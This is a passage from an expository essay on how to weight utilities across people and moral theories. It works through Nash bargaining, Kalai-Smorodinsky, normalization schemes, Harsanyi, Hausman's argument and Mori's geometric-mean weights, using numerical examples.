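If the group can also choose lotteries, x* has the highest weighted sum among all possibilities, not only among those nearby. Each person's gain at x* equals 1 on this scale.

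With S as the fallback, Nash's rule selects Q, where Ann gains 75 and Bob gains 60. The implied weight is r = 75/60 = 1.25. At this weight, P and Q both total 150 and R totals 125. P and Q tie because 1.25 is the threshold between them, and Nash's rule selects Q because its product of gains is larger.

This scale depends on the solution, so nobody can use it to find the solution. Armstrong calls a normalization collective if a party's scale may depend on the other parties' utilities, and individual otherwise. Nash's rule is collective, so the same preferences can have different weights in different groups.

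The rule needs no interpersonal comparison because any change of unit cancels out. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply the rule to moral theories by raising each theory's gain to the power of its credence p:

(u₁(x) − u₁(d))^p₁ × (u₂(x) − u₂(d))^p₂

This also avoids the double counting. Splitting a theory with 90% credence into nine copies with 10% each makes no difference, because the product of nine factors of g^0.1 is g^0.9. In the restaurant example, with each person's worst restaurant as the fallback, Nash's rule selects the Italian restaurant. The steakhouse gives the tenth friend no gain, so its product is zero.

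### The price of multiplying

Nash's rule violates an assumption of Harsanyi's theorem for adding utilities, that the group ranks gambles by expected utility. Suppose Bob valued Q at 54 instead of 60. No weighted sum would then select Q. With lotteries available and S as the fallback, Nash's rule would select a gamble with a 5/6 chance of P and a 1/6 chance of R. The gamble is worth 83.3 to Ann and 50 to Bob, so its product is 4,167, higher than P's 4,000 and R's zero. The group would therefore prefer the gamble to both of its possible prizes, which is impossible if it ranks gambles by expected utility.

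Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss a donor, James, who is unsure whether poverty or animal welfare is the better cause and wants to split his budget between them. Nash's rule can justify the split even if each theory's value rises in direct proportion to the money spent. But giving the whole budget to one cause, chosen by a suitably weighted lottery, does equally well under the rule. Most people who want to split their donations would not accept the lottery instead, so the rule doesn't capture their reason for splitting.

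The result can also depend on how a person divides up her decisions. In another of their cases, Jenny has to decide whether to kill one person to save two, and whether to spend $1 million on reducing extinction risk or on helping homeless people. She has 50% credence in utilitarianism and 50% in common-sense morality. Utilitarianism favours killing and reducing extinction risk, and the donation matters far more on that theory. Common-sense morality favours the opposite on both questions, and the killing matters far more. If she treats them as a single decision, then under Nash's rule she should not kill and should reduce extinction risk, which is worth 9 on both theories. If she takes them separately, she should flip a coin for each, which has an expected value of 0 on both. A weighted sum with fixed weights gives the same answer either way if the two questions are independent.

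Mainly for these reasons, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in this draft that bargaining is worse than at least one version of adding normalized values.

### Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rule that also depends on each party's best attainable outcome. It assigns each party a utility of 0 for the fallback and 1 for that best outcome, then selects the highest point at which all parties have equal utility. With S as the fallback, Ann's and Bob's scales both run from 0 to 100, as under range normalization. The rule selects a lottery with an 87% chance of Q and a 13% chance of R, which is worth 65.2 to each of them. Maximizing the sum on these scales would instead select P, which is worth 100 to Ann and 40 to Bob. A weighted sum permits the lottery only when r is 1.875, where Q and R tie.

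Kalai and Smorodinsky differ from Nash on which options may affect the result. Nash's rule satisfies a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is different from Arrow's condition of the same name. Under Nash's condition, removing options that the group would not have chosen must not change its choice, as long as the fallback stays the same. Kalai and Smorodinsky instead require that a party should not do worse when its best attainable outcome improves. *Efficiency versus equality in bargaining* (Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen, 2019) reports that people in a bargaining experiment showed a compromise effect, which violates Nash's condition. The experiment does not establish whether people should bargain this way.

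A stronger objection to Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule is that it can treat parties who want the same thing as a single party. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Johannes Treutlein considers three players who have one unit of surplus to divide. The first two have the same utility function, so whatever benefits one benefits the other. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives this pair half of the surplus. Nash's rule gives them two thirds, because it maximizes x × x × (1 − x), where x is the pair's share.

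Armstrong's *Gains from trade* also scales each utility from the fallback to the best attainable outcome, but adds the scaled utilities instead of equalizing them. He wants the scale to reflect power, and imagines a galactic republic meeting a slug that may own one leaf. The republic would gain at most a leaf by controlling the slug's decisions, while the slug would gain a galaxy by controlling the republic's. Scaling the utilities to make these two gains equal gives the republic nearly all the weight. This weighting may predict which deals a powerful party would accept, but it is a poor guide to whose interests ought to count.

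### What the fallback decides

Nash's rule doesn't require choosing weights, but the choice of fallback affects the result in much the same way. The table below shows what the rule selects for Ann and Bob under five fallbacks, with lotteries allowed.

| Fallback | Worth to Ann, Bob | Nash's choice | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 75, 50 | 25% P, 75% Q | 81.3 | 55 |
| S | 0, 0 | Q | 75 | 60 |
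| Each person's worst among P, Q and R | 0, 40 | 75% Q, 25% R | 56.3 | 70 |
| Random dictator | 50, 70 | 71% Q, 29% R | 53.1 | 71.7 |
| T | 0, 50 | 62.5% Q, 37.5% R | 46.9 | 75 |

When people negotiate, the fallback may be a matter of fact. Two traders who fail to agree, for example, keep their own goods. Moral theories don't really negotiate, so nothing corresponds to their failing to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several candidates for the fallback, including the worst option according to each theory, the random dictator and doing nothing, and find none of them uniquely compelling.

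The choice of fallback can even let an improbable theory prevail. Suppose Sophie can lie to save her family of five, and has 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. If the fallback is the worse of her two options on each theory, then under Nash's rule she should lie with 99% probability. Now suppose the fallback is 500 lives worse than telling the truth on utilitarianism, and exactly as bad as lying on the absolutist theory. On utilitarianism, telling the truth gains 500 lives, and saving her family would increase that gain by only 1%. Lying would remove the absolutist theory's entire gain, so under Nash's rule she should tell the truth for certain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explain that a theory has a weak bargaining position if the fallback is terrible by its standards, and that this can outweigh a large advantage in credence.

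Parties who can influence the fallback have a reason to make it worse for others. Treutlein gives an example in which two players each get 3 if they act independently. With this as the fallback, Nash's rule gives them 4 each. But the second player can threaten an action that would reduce its own payoff to 2 and the first player's to −3. If the threatened outcome becomes the fallback, the rule gives the first player 2.5 (a gain of 5.5) and the second 4.75 (a gain of 2.75). The first player then gets less than the 3 it would have had if both had acted independently.

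Nash proposed conditions that support using such threats as the fallback. Treutlein replies that these conditions assume agents can commit to harmful actions, and that rational agents should perhaps refuse to give in to coercion. *Gains from trade* suggests that a threat differs from an offer in that it makes the fallback worse, whereas an offer improves on it. Threats can also be wasteful even if nobody carries them out. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* models countries that can arm before they settle a dispute, and associates greater sensitivity to the payoffs from war with more arming and more waste.

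### Must everyone gain?

Maximizing a normalized sum can leave a party worse off than its fallback, which Nash's rule never does. This risk is Treutlein's main objection to variance normalization. He studies cooperation between distant agents who cannot communicate but reason in similar ways, and he argues that a rational agent will not join a compromise from which it expects to lose.

In his example, player 1 can give up 1 unit to give player 2 a gain of 3. Player 2 can either act in its own interest or give up 1 unit to reduce player 1's payoff by 3. From best to worst for each player, the four possible outcomes are worth 0, −1, −3 and −4 to player 1, and 3, 2, 0 and −1 to player 2. The gaps between successive values are the same for both, so their variances are equal. The highest total is 3 − 1 = 2, which leaves player 1 with −1 instead of the 0 it would have if both acted in their own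 interest. Range and mean-max normalization give the same result.

The example is weaker than it looks, because no outcome would give player 1 a gain, and Treutlein's framework assumes that every party can gain from some agreement. Ann and Bob provide a better example. If they will flip a coin between P and R unless they agree, Bob's fallback is worth 70 to him. Variance normalization selects Q, which is worth 60 to him, even though the lottery in the table would leave both better off than the coin flip.

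Armstrong defends allowing losses. On his scale, an agreement might raise one party's utility by 1/2 and lower the other's by 1/4. If a party is equally likely to be on either side of such agreements, accepting them all has an expected value of (1/2 − 1/4)/2 = 1/8 per agreement, while rejecting them all has a value of zero. Player 1 could accept a loss of 1 for the same reason if it expected to be in player 2's position next time, since the two agreements together would give each player a net gain of 2.

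This argument holds only if the parties' prospects are roughly symmetrical. A commenter on *Gains from trade* imagines that Alice is equally likely to meet Carol, who has slightly more resources than she does, or Dave, who has almost none. If everyone's utility is proportional to their resources, Armstrong's rule gives everything to whoever starts with more. Alice would lose everything if she met Carol and gain almost nothing if she met Dave, so she has good reason to refuse.

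Requiring everyone to gain is reasonable when the parties are free to refuse and have a right to what they would keep by refusing. Neither condition holds for moral theories. A theory can't withdraw from Sophie's deliberations, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defend variance normalization as a way to give theories equal say, which a theory can have and still lose a particular decision. Citizens often can't withdraw either, and the existing situation may be unjust. If a factory dumps waste in a river, requiring everyone to gain would let its owner block a ban until the people downstream paid him to stop.

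## Scales taken from welfare or ethical judgement, and the view that no scale exists

The people downstream of the factory could complain more simply that the waste harms them far more than a ban would harm the owner. If they are right, any scale that makes the two stakes equal by definition is factually wrong.

Suppose there are only two options. Under the first, Mia gets tea and Noor is tortured. Under the second, Mia gets coffee and Noor goes free. Mia mildly prefers tea. Range normalization sets each woman's range to 1, so the options tie, and adding a second person in Mia's position would make the option with torture win. Variance normalization and the other measures of spread give the same result when there are only two options.

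Widening the set of options helps, for example by including torture for Mia. Suppose she would risk torture for tea only if the chance were below one in a billion. Tea is then worth a billionth of her range, and it would take about a billion tea drinkers to outweigh Noor. But this works only because torture is about equally bad for both women. If Mia could feel almost no pain, her range would shrink, and dividing by it would give her taste for tea much more weight, even though she enjoyed tea no more than before.

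Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, assume that some comparisons of well-being between people are true. For example, if Donald gives $5 towards a mosquito net for a child in a malarial region, he loses far less than the child can expect to gain. This is a unit comparison, which concerns the size of gains and losses, rather than a level comparison, which concerns who is better off. Adding utilities requires only unit comparisons. Anyone who rejects formal scales because they distort such facts has to explain where the facts come from.

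### Happiness

The oldest approach uses happiness as the common scale. According to *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, classical economists used "utility" to mean satisfaction, and most economists began using it to mean only an ordering of preferences in the 1930s. Francis Edgeworth proposed measuring satisfaction in units of the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice, and he counted each unit equally for everyone.

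Such thresholds also affect choices. Someone may be unable to tell 10 grams of sugar from 11, or 11 from 12, but able to tell 10 from 15. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* points out that these thresholds determine a person's utility function almost uniquely and make comparisons between people meaningful. The paper does not claim that comparisons ought to rest on them, and there is good reason to doubt that they should. If a wine taster can distinguish fifty steps between the worst wine and the best, and a novice only five, the taster's gain from switching from the worst to the best counts ten times as much as the novice's, even though the taster may not enjoy the change ten times as much.

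The main difficulty with happiness is measuring it. The economist William Stanley Jevons, quoted by Levy and Peart in *The Inscrutability of the Mind* (2016), wrote that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another, and that nobody could discover the difference if the ratio were the same for every feeling. This ratio corresponds to the arbitrary multiplier of a utility function. Greaves and Lederman suggest that a hedonist, who thinks well-being consists in pleasure, can appeal to similarities between brains. That is reasonable for most pairs of people, but it supports only rough comparisons, not a precise value of r.

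Happiness may also not match the utilities that need weights. Suppose P, Q and R would give Ann 100, 90 and 0 units of happiness, but her attitudes to gambles gave Q a utility of 75. No multiplier turns one set of numbers into the other. A welfare scale can supply weights for utilities only if the ratios between gains in welfare equal the ratios between gains in utility. Greaves and Lederman call this assumption Bernoulli's hypothesis and note that Sen and John Weymark have contested it.

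### Being in another person's position

Harsanyi and Arrow looked for the scale in what economists call extended preferences. Suppose Makena likes meat and Laurence likes fish. Makena may also have an extended preference between eating meat as herself, with her own tastes, and eating fish as Laurence, with his. Greaves and Lederman defend the idea against the charge of incoherence. They argue that someone who wishes to be Queen Victoria does not want two people to be identical, just as a man who discovers that he himself is spilling sugar learns more than that a man with his name is spilling it.

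Extended preferences over gambles would determine the relative weight of Ann and Bob. Suppose an observer is indifferent between two gambles. The first gives an equal chance of being Ann with P or Bob with S, and the second gives an equal chance of being Ann with S or Bob with Q. Moving from the second gamble to the first gains 100 of Ann's points and loses 60 of Bob's. If the observer respects each person's preferences about their own life, 100 = 60r, so r = 1.67 and Q wins.

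Another observer might choose differently, which would produce a different scale. Harsanyi argued that this cannot happen if we describe the alternatives fully. If one person prefers an adventurous life and another a quiet one, something in their genes or upbringing explains the difference. He thought that if the description of each life included those causes, everyone would rank the lives in the same way.

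Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, identifies the mistake in this argument. Suppose age t determines how much a person cares about comfort c relative to excitement e:

U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e

Dividing by t/100 gives another function that represents the same preferences at any given age:

V = log c + (100/t − 1) log e

With logarithms to base 10, c = 1,000 and e = 10, U rises from 1.5 at age 25 to 2 at age 50, while V falls from 6 to 4. We therefore can't use the law connecting age with preferences to determine at which age the person is better off. Replacing U with V multiplies a 25-year-old's utilities by 4 and a 50-year-old's by 2, so the choice between U and V determines the relative weight of the two ages.

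A complete description does not produce agreement either. Broome prefers an academic's life, with an academic's values, to a financial adviser's life with the adviser's values, and he expects the adviser to have the opposite preference. He knows what caused his values, but he still holds them when he compares the two lives. He doubts that he or the adviser is irrational or misinformed.

Disagreement of this kind can also make the comparisons inconsistent. In an example from Greaves and Lederman, two people, here called Olga and Neil, both prefer plan A to plan B. Everyone would rather be Olga under B than Neil under A, and would also rather be Neil under B than Olga under A. If well-being follows people's preferences about their own lives and any unanimous extended preferences, we get a cycle:

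Olga under A > Olga under B > Neil under A > Neil under B > Olga under A

Each person's own ranking is consistent, because Olga would rather be Neil under B than Neil under A, even though Neil prefers A.

A rule that everyone must defer to Neil about Neil's life would prevent the cycle, but ordinary standards of rationality don't include such a rule. Greaves and Lederman consider requiring that rational preferences never contradict the facts about well-being. Two lives are then incomparable whenever rational people disagree about them, and a single person who considered education harmful could block any conclusion that more education makes a life better. Requiring all rational people to agree would remove the incomparability but make the account circular, since preferences would be rational because they match well-being, and well-being would be whatever rational preferences favour.

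Broome concludes that comparisons of well-being are possible but must rest on something other than preferences. The legal scholar Matthew Adler treats Makena's supposed preference as a belief about who is better off. Greaves and Lederman object that he thereby gives up on deriving comparisons from preferences. Someone who only wants a scale can give that up, but still needs to explain what would make the belief true.

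### Weights that an evaluator states

An evaluator can also supply the weights directly. Harsanyi begins his 1955 paper with the economist Abram Bergson's proposal for a social welfare function whose form depends on the evaluator's own ethical or political judgements. "Bob counts double" has no meaning until both units are fixed, so the evaluator has to judge particular changes. In the example, moving from S to T affects only Bob, by 50 points, and moving from T to U affects only Ann, by 75. An evaluator who considers the two changes equally important sets r at 1.5, which selects Q, while one who thinks Bob's change matters twice as much sets r at 3, which selects R.

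The main difficulty is that the method cannot settle a dispute between these evaluators. A weight of 1.5 is also ambiguous, since it could mean that Bob gains more per point or that his gains deserve priority. The poverty-line scale leaves fewer choices to the evaluator, but setting the line is also an ethical judgement. When weights are stated, critics can at least see which judgement they are disputing.

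### Hausman's argument against preference satisfaction

For the philosopher Daniel Hausman, the trouble lies in the theory that well-being consists in the satisfaction of preferences. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note* (1996), states his argument of the previous year as three premises:

1. The zero-one rule is the only way to compare different people's preferences.
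2. The zero-one rule is unfair.
3. A theory of well-being is untenable if it doesn't permit ethically acceptable comparisons between people.

If all three are true, well-being is not preference satisfaction.

Hausman's case for the first premise starts from the definition of utility. According to an AI-written summary of *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons* that Hausman has called accurate, he insists that utility only indicates where an outcome stands in someone's ranking. A person has no preferences satisfied at the bottom of their ranking and all of them satisfied at the top. Anyone who claims that Jill's bottom is lower than Ira's is therefore assuming some good besides preference satisfaction.

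He supports this with a case in which someone's preferences change. Suppose Jill and Ira are both at the bottom of their rankings, but Jill is worse off. If Jill then comes to have exactly Ira's preferences while remaining at the bottom, her preferences are no better satisfied than before, so her well-being hasn't changed. But she now occupies the same place in the same ranking as Ira, so she must be as well off as he is, and her well-being must have risen. The contradiction doesn't arise if the two were equally well off from the start. Once both ends of the scale are fixed, attitudes to gambles determine every point between them, provided that the utility function has an upper and a lower limit.

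This defence doesn't appeal to fairness. The range covers everything a person has ever conceived of, not only the available options, so Mia's tea takes up a tiny part of her scale. But Hausman accepts another strange consequence of the rule. If someone's life is at 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and she then imagines a new kind of bliss worth 200, her satisfaction falls from 0.6 to 0.3, though nothing else in her life has changed.

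Hausman uses such results to support the second premise. Critics of the zero-one rule, including John Rawls, pointed out that people at the same point in their rankings are not always equally well off. Hausman agrees but blames the preference theory, not the rule. In the comments on the summary, one reader objects that a bacterium's move from its worst state to its best would count as much as a human's. Another replies that this follows only if bacteria have preferences that matter morally.

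The third premise rests on the claim that benevolence and justice both require us to judge who would gain or lose more, or who is worse off. A theory of well-being that makes acceptable judgements of this kind impossible therefore cannot serve either.

### Whether other scales defeat the argument

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that the first premise is clearly false, because variance normalization and the other statistical scales also compare strengths of preference. This refutes the claim that only one scale is possible, but it doesn't show that another scale measures how far people's preferences are satisfied. Under variance normalization, moving from worst to best is worth 2.35 to Ann and 3.40 to Bob. Hausman could ask what Bob gains beyond the complete satisfaction that Ann also gets. A defender of variance normalization can answer that the scale equalizes influence, but then it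 isn't a measure of well-being and doesn't undermine Hausman's argument.

Hausman also objects to any scale that depends on counting options. For rankings that don't record strength of preference, he rejects locating an outcome by the number of alternatives above and below it, because there is no correct way to divide up the alternatives. The same problem affects a mean or a variance over everything a person can conceive of.

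Even if the reply succeeds, a broader version of the argument still applies. Greaves and Lederman call the zero-one rule and variance normalization structuralist because both rules derive comparisons from the structure of each person's preferences. Every such scale gives equal weight to two people whose preferences have the same structure. The resident with a sleep disorder and the one who dislikes the bus's colour would therefore count equally under all of them. If that is unacceptable, one can't defend the preference theory by replacing the zero-one rule with another structuralist scale.

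The preference theorist has a better chance by denying that the structure of preferences contains all the relevant facts. Greaves and Lederman sketch a "primitivist" view on which one person can simply want something more than another does, as when one child wants a scoop of ice cream more than another child does. *Interpersonal comparisons with preferences and desires* (Barrett 2019) also defends comparisons by distinguishing desires from preferences. This approach rejects Hausman's starting point that the theory has only rankings to work with. It also brings back Jevons's problem of finding out how strong the desires are.

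Weintraub disputes the first premise as well, and argues that the third, if correct, would undermine other plausible theories of the good. Hedonism may be one of them if nobody can compare the intensity of happiness across people. A hedonist can answer that a comparison may be true even if nobody can verify it, so the third premise needs to specify whether a theory must make comparisons true or allow people to verify them.

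### Robbins and the limits of economics

Lionel Robbins was sceptical for a different reason. He denied that economics could establish comparisons of utility between people, but as an article on Mises Wire points out, his 1938 comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, did not dismiss them as meaningless. He introduced the comment by saying that his disagreement with the economist Roy Harrod had only slight practical implications.

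Robbins recommended separating economics from ethics rather than presenting a sum of utilities as science. Economists could endorse a change that everyone prefers without comparing people's gains. To go further, they needed the ethical assumption, cited by Karni and Weymark, that people are equally capable of satisfaction. *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, by Robbins's critic Murray Rothbard, reports a qualified version of this assumption, in which people have equal capacity in similar circumstances.

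Unanimity alone can't justify releasing Noor, because Mia prefers tea. The ethical assumption can, and it differs from assuming equal ranges over the two available options. If Mia would suffer as much as Noor in Noor's position, and would gladly give up tea to avoid it, then releasing Noor matters more than Mia's tea. This conclusion depends mostly on the qualification about similar circumstances, which also makes the assumption hard to apply to people who differ in health or temperament.

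### Moral theories without a common unit

The view that there is nothing to compare is more plausible for moral theories than for people, because theories do not have similar brains or circumstances on which to base a comparison. Suppose a policy would cut average well-being from 10 to 5 and raise the population from one billion to four billion. Average utilitarianism counts this as a loss of 5, and total utilitarianism counts it as a gain of 10 billion. Nothing in either theory determines how many units of one equal a unit of the other.

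Broome has no doubt that we can compare people, but he holds that most theories of value cannot be compared in this way. In a passage that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues quote from his book *Climate Matters*, he concludes that expected value can rarely help with uncertainty about value, and he offers no other method.

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman's *In Defence of My Favourite Theory* denies that comparisons between theories are possible and recommends following the theory in which one has the most credence. When there are only two options, this rule gives the same verdicts as rescaling within each decision, so Sophie would lie to spare a stranger five minutes' wait as readily as to save her family. Gustafsson's later example of going up or down therefore counts against this rule too.

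Complete incomparability is also hard to believe for closely related theories. Two forms of utilitarianism that differ only on whether fish matter seem to have a common unit, namely human well-being. Scepticism is more plausible for pairs such as absolutism and utilitarianism, which share nothing that suggests a common unit.

### Weights from people's concern for one another

People compare each other's interests when they vote or give to charity. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (Mori, 2026) uses these comparisons to set the weights on individual utilities. It divides a social outcome into an outcome for each person, and each person's utility into a self-regarding part, for their own outcome, and an other-regarding part, for everyone else's. Dividing utility this way assumes that nobody cares how their own outcome is correlated with other people's.

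Mori then requires individual sovereignty, which means that if two gambles differ only in what one person faces, society must rank them as that person does. A seat-belt law violates this condition if it protects only the passenger and the passenger would rather take the risk. Mori proves that a society that respects sovereignty and ranks gambles by expected utility must maximize a weighted sum of the self-regarding utilities, where concern for others can affect only the weights.

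The sovereignty condition rules out little when people's outcomes depend on each other. If three people must occupy three houses, nobody can move without someone else moving too, so the condition rules out nothing. Adding a vacant house restores the theorem, because people can then move one at a time.

To find the weights, Mori makes the strong assumption that everyone cares at least a little about everyone else and adopts each person's own attitude to risk when judging that person's outcomes. If aᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j's self-regarding utility, society's weight for j is the geometric mean

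(a₁ⱼ × a₂ⱼ × … × aₙⱼ)^(1/n)

One of his examples has three people, here called Ann, Bob and Carol:

| | Ann's weight | Bob's weight | Carol's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| According to Ann | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| According to Bob | 1 | 1 | 1/8 |
| According to Carol | 1 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Society | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The rows don't need to be normalized first, because doubling every number in Bob's row multiplies all three of society's weights by the same amount and leaves their ratios unchanged. An ordinary average of the ratios would be inconsistent. The three people value Ann's utility at 1, 8 and 1 times Carol's, for an average of 3.33. But the reversed ratios of 1, 1/8 and 1 average 0.71, which implies that Ann counts only 1.41 times as much as Carol. With the geometric mean, Ann counts twice as much as Carol whichever way the ratios are taken.

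Mori's rule can reject a policy that everyone supports. Suppose a policy takes 1 unit from Ann and gives 0.95 each to Bob and Carol. By the weights in the table, the policy is worth 0.9 to Ann and about 0.07 each to Bob and Carol, so all three support it. The rule gives it a social value of −1 + 0.475 + 0.475 = −0.05, so society rejects it. This violates the unanimity condition behind Harsanyi's theorem, a condition Mori regards as less compelling when people have preferences about each other's lives.

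Mori objects to how relative utilitarianism handles decisions that affect only some people. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol each have a self-regarding utility that runs from 0 to 1, and each gives a weight of 8 to their own and 1 to each of the others'. Range normalization divides everyone's weights by 10, so all three end up with equal total weight. If Ann's concern for Carol then rises from 1 to 11, Ann's range doubles to 20. Her total weight falls to 0.6 and Bob's to 0.95, so she loses influence in a dispute that concerns only her and Bob. Mori's central axiom, independence of outside concerns, rules this out. With three or more people, his rule is the only one that satisfies the axiom, treats people anonymously, and adopts any preferences that everyone shares.

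A defender of equal ranges could apply them only to the self-regarding parts. Ann's concern for Carol would then make no difference, but the rule would give everyone equal weight even if all three agreed that Carol should count double.

Mori worries that society inherits people's prejudices. Citizens may give less weight to others because of race, gender or class, and someone with many friends or a large family may count for more than someone without them. He notes that relative utilitarianism has the same problem when people's utilities include their attitudes to others. But the geometric mean can make it much worse. In the example with weights of 8 and 1, if Ann cut Carol's weight from 1 to 1/1,000, Carol's weight relative to Bob's would fall from 1 to 0.1 under Mori's rule, but only to 0.89 under relative utilitarianism. Mori suggests that if his rule describes how political systems compare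 people's interests, the danger of prejudice justifies having courts and constitutions that respond less directly to citizens' preferences.

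## Which options and probabilities the scale is computed from

Mori's weights come from people's concern for one another. Most of the other schemes compute each person's scale from a list of options, so someone has to decide which options to include and how much each should count.

### Options that nobody would choose

Deleting S from the list changes Ann and Bob's choice, even though both rank it last. Under range normalization, r rises from 1 to 1.67 and Q wins instead of P, just as when S, T and U were all left out. Under variance normalization, the standard deviations become 41.8 for Ann and 21.0 for Bob, so r rises from 1.44 to 1.99 and R wins instead of Q.

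Copying an option doesn't change a range, because the best and worst values stay the same, but it does change a variance. Suppose the list contains S three times instead of once. S is an outlier for Bob, so the two extra copies raise his standard deviation from 29.4 to 33.4. Ann already has three options at 0, and hers falls slightly, from 42.5 to 41.0. Under variance normalization, r drops to 1.23, just below the threshold of 1.25, and P wins. Sixteen extra copies of T would instead raise r to 1.88, just above the threshold of 1.875, and R would win. Whoever draws up the list can therefore make P, Q or R win by choosing how many times to include S and T, which could never win themselves.

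All these results violate Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, since nobody has changed their attitude to P, Q or R. Dhillon and Mertens defend such violations by opening their paper with a quotation to the effect that Arrow's condition "must be violated" if comparisons between people have to rest on preferences. The reason is that strength of preference can be measured only by using a third option. The abstract doesn't attribute the quotation, but it is very probably from the second edition (1963) of Arrow's own *Social Choice and Individual Values*.

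In the first edition, Arrow had called the sum of range-normalized utilities "extremely unsatisfactory". *Quantifying Inefficiency* reports that he objected because adding or removing dominated options can change the result. That complaint is compatible with the later argument, which shows that some third option has to affect the comparison, but not that S does, because R is enough to measure Ann's gap between P and Q. Armstrong notes that no normalization can satisfy both unanimity and independence unless it makes one party a dictator. A defender of normalization therefore has to say which third options should count.

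### Counting only undominated options

*Quantifying Inefficiency* avoids the problem by taking each person's range over only the Pareto frontier, the set of undominated options and lotteries. For Ann and Bob, r is then 1.67 whether or not the list includes S, T, U or copies of them.

The paper derives this scale from a weakened independence condition and five other conditions. Under the independence condition, removing options must not change the differences in social value among those that remain, as long as everyone's best option and worst undominated option keep their values. The other conditions require the scores to respect unanimity, treat people alike, give a lottery its expected score, stay consistent when the whole group is duplicated, and reach zero for some option in every decision. Together, the six conditions determine every option's score, up to a single choice of unit for all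 decisions. The score is the average loss per person compared with the best available option. Q scores 0, P and R each score 0.042, and S scores 0.875.

Undominated options that lose can still affect the result. Deleting R leaves only P and Q on the frontier, so Ann's range is 25 and Bob's is 20. Then r is 1.25, and P ties with Q.

The scale can also change abruptly. Suppose the list includes another option, V, worth 100 to Ann and 0 to Bob. P dominates V, so r stays at 1.67 and Q wins. If V were worth 101 to Ann, no option would dominate it. Bob's range would grow from 60 to 100, r would fall to 1.01, and P would win. A one-point change in Ann's utility for a losing option would therefore reduce Bob's weight by about 40%. Under ordinary range normalization, the same change would only raise r from 1 to 1.01.

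Someone who is indifferent along the whole frontier has a range of zero, so the paper excludes decisions involving such a person. Finding the frontier can also be difficult. When a group divides up objects, no known method can quickly determine in every case whether some undominated allocation gives a particular object to a particular person. But the scale needs only the least preferred object each person receives across all undominated allocations, and the paper gives a fast algorithm for finding it.

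### One scale for each decision or one for all

Another response to the deletion of S from the agenda is to keep using it to compute the scale. Dhillon and Mertens, as quoted in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, want the option set to include each person's best and worst alternatives within a "universal" set. This gives a broad scale, which stays fixed across decisions, whereas a narrow scale uses only the options in the decision at hand.

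Narrow scales can produce cycles, as in the case of Sophie's three theories. An example in the appendix to *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* also gives the size of each preference, which allows a comparison with a fixed scale. Its numbers work for a board with ten members who have to choose among A, B and C:

| Members | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
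| Four | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Three | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Three | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When only two options are available, every narrow scheme amounts to majority voting. B beats A by 7 votes to 3, C beats B by 7 to 3, and A beats C by 6 to 4. A board that started with A would therefore pay a small fee to switch to B, another to switch to C, and a third to return to A.

On the fixed scale in the table, A totals 9, B totals 10 and C totals 11, so there is no cycle. This ranking differs from the votes only on A and C. Six members prefer A by 1 point each and four prefer C by 2 points each, so C leads by 8 points to 6. Rescaling within the decision makes the 2-point and 1-point gaps equal, so the larger group's choice, A, wins.

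Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider the cycle a reason to reject narrow scales, though not necessarily a decisive one. They give more weight to the objection that narrow scales cannot let a decision matter more to one party than to another. Suppose Ann and Bob disagree about which city to move to and which sofa to buy. Ann values getting her way at 90 points for the city and 10 for the sofa, while Bob values it at 20 and 40. A narrow scale makes each decision a tie. If they flip a coin for each, Ann can expect to gain 50 points in total and Bob 30.

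A broad range scale divides each person's utilities by their average range across decisions. If the two decisions are equally likely, the averages are 50 for Ann and 30 for Bob. The city is then worth 1.8 to Ann and 0.67 to Bob, and the sofa is worth 0.2 to Ann and 1.33 to Bob. Ann chooses the city and gains 90 points, and Bob chooses the sofa and gains 40. Both do better than with the coin flips.

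### Disagreement about the probabilities

A broad scale depends on how likely each decision is. Suppose Ann and Bob calculate r from the city and sofa decisions, then apply it to the choice among options P to U, which is too rare to affect the averages:

| Chance of a city decision | Ann's average range | Bob's average range | r | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 38 | 0.47 | P |
| 50% | 50 | 30 | 1.67 | Q |
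| 90% | 82 | 22 | 3.73 | R |

The six options are the same in every row. Ann and Bob could agree on every fact about those options and still disagree about r, because they expect different decisions in the future.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues avoid using a decision-maker's current probabilities, because the scale would then change as she learned more. It might then be the case that she should choose one option even though she knows she will later wish she had chosen another. Her fundamental prior does not change as she learns. For a subjective Bayesian, who thinks rational people can start with different probabilities, this prior is just a psychological fact about her. An objective Bayesian thinks there are facts about what it should be.

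A group also has to decide whose prior to use. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that disagreement about probabilities is a general problem for combining preferences. They cite Broome's result that when people disagree in this way, a group's preferences cannot both be coherent and respect unanimity. Any method therefore has to assume shared probabilities, so they conclude that variance normalization creates no additional problem.

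The reply works when the options are uncertain. But each of the six options has a known value to Ann and Bob, so adding their utilities with a given r doesn't require probabilities. The disagreement about cities and sofas is an additional problem because it matters only when the scale is broad.

Broad scales are also hard to apply, because one has to know where an option stands among all the options that might ever arise. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this, since they are looking for a criterion of what is right under moral uncertainty and leave open which rules people should try to follow. That is a reasonable aim for a theory, but a group that has to decide needs a scale it can calculate.

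### Utilities without limits

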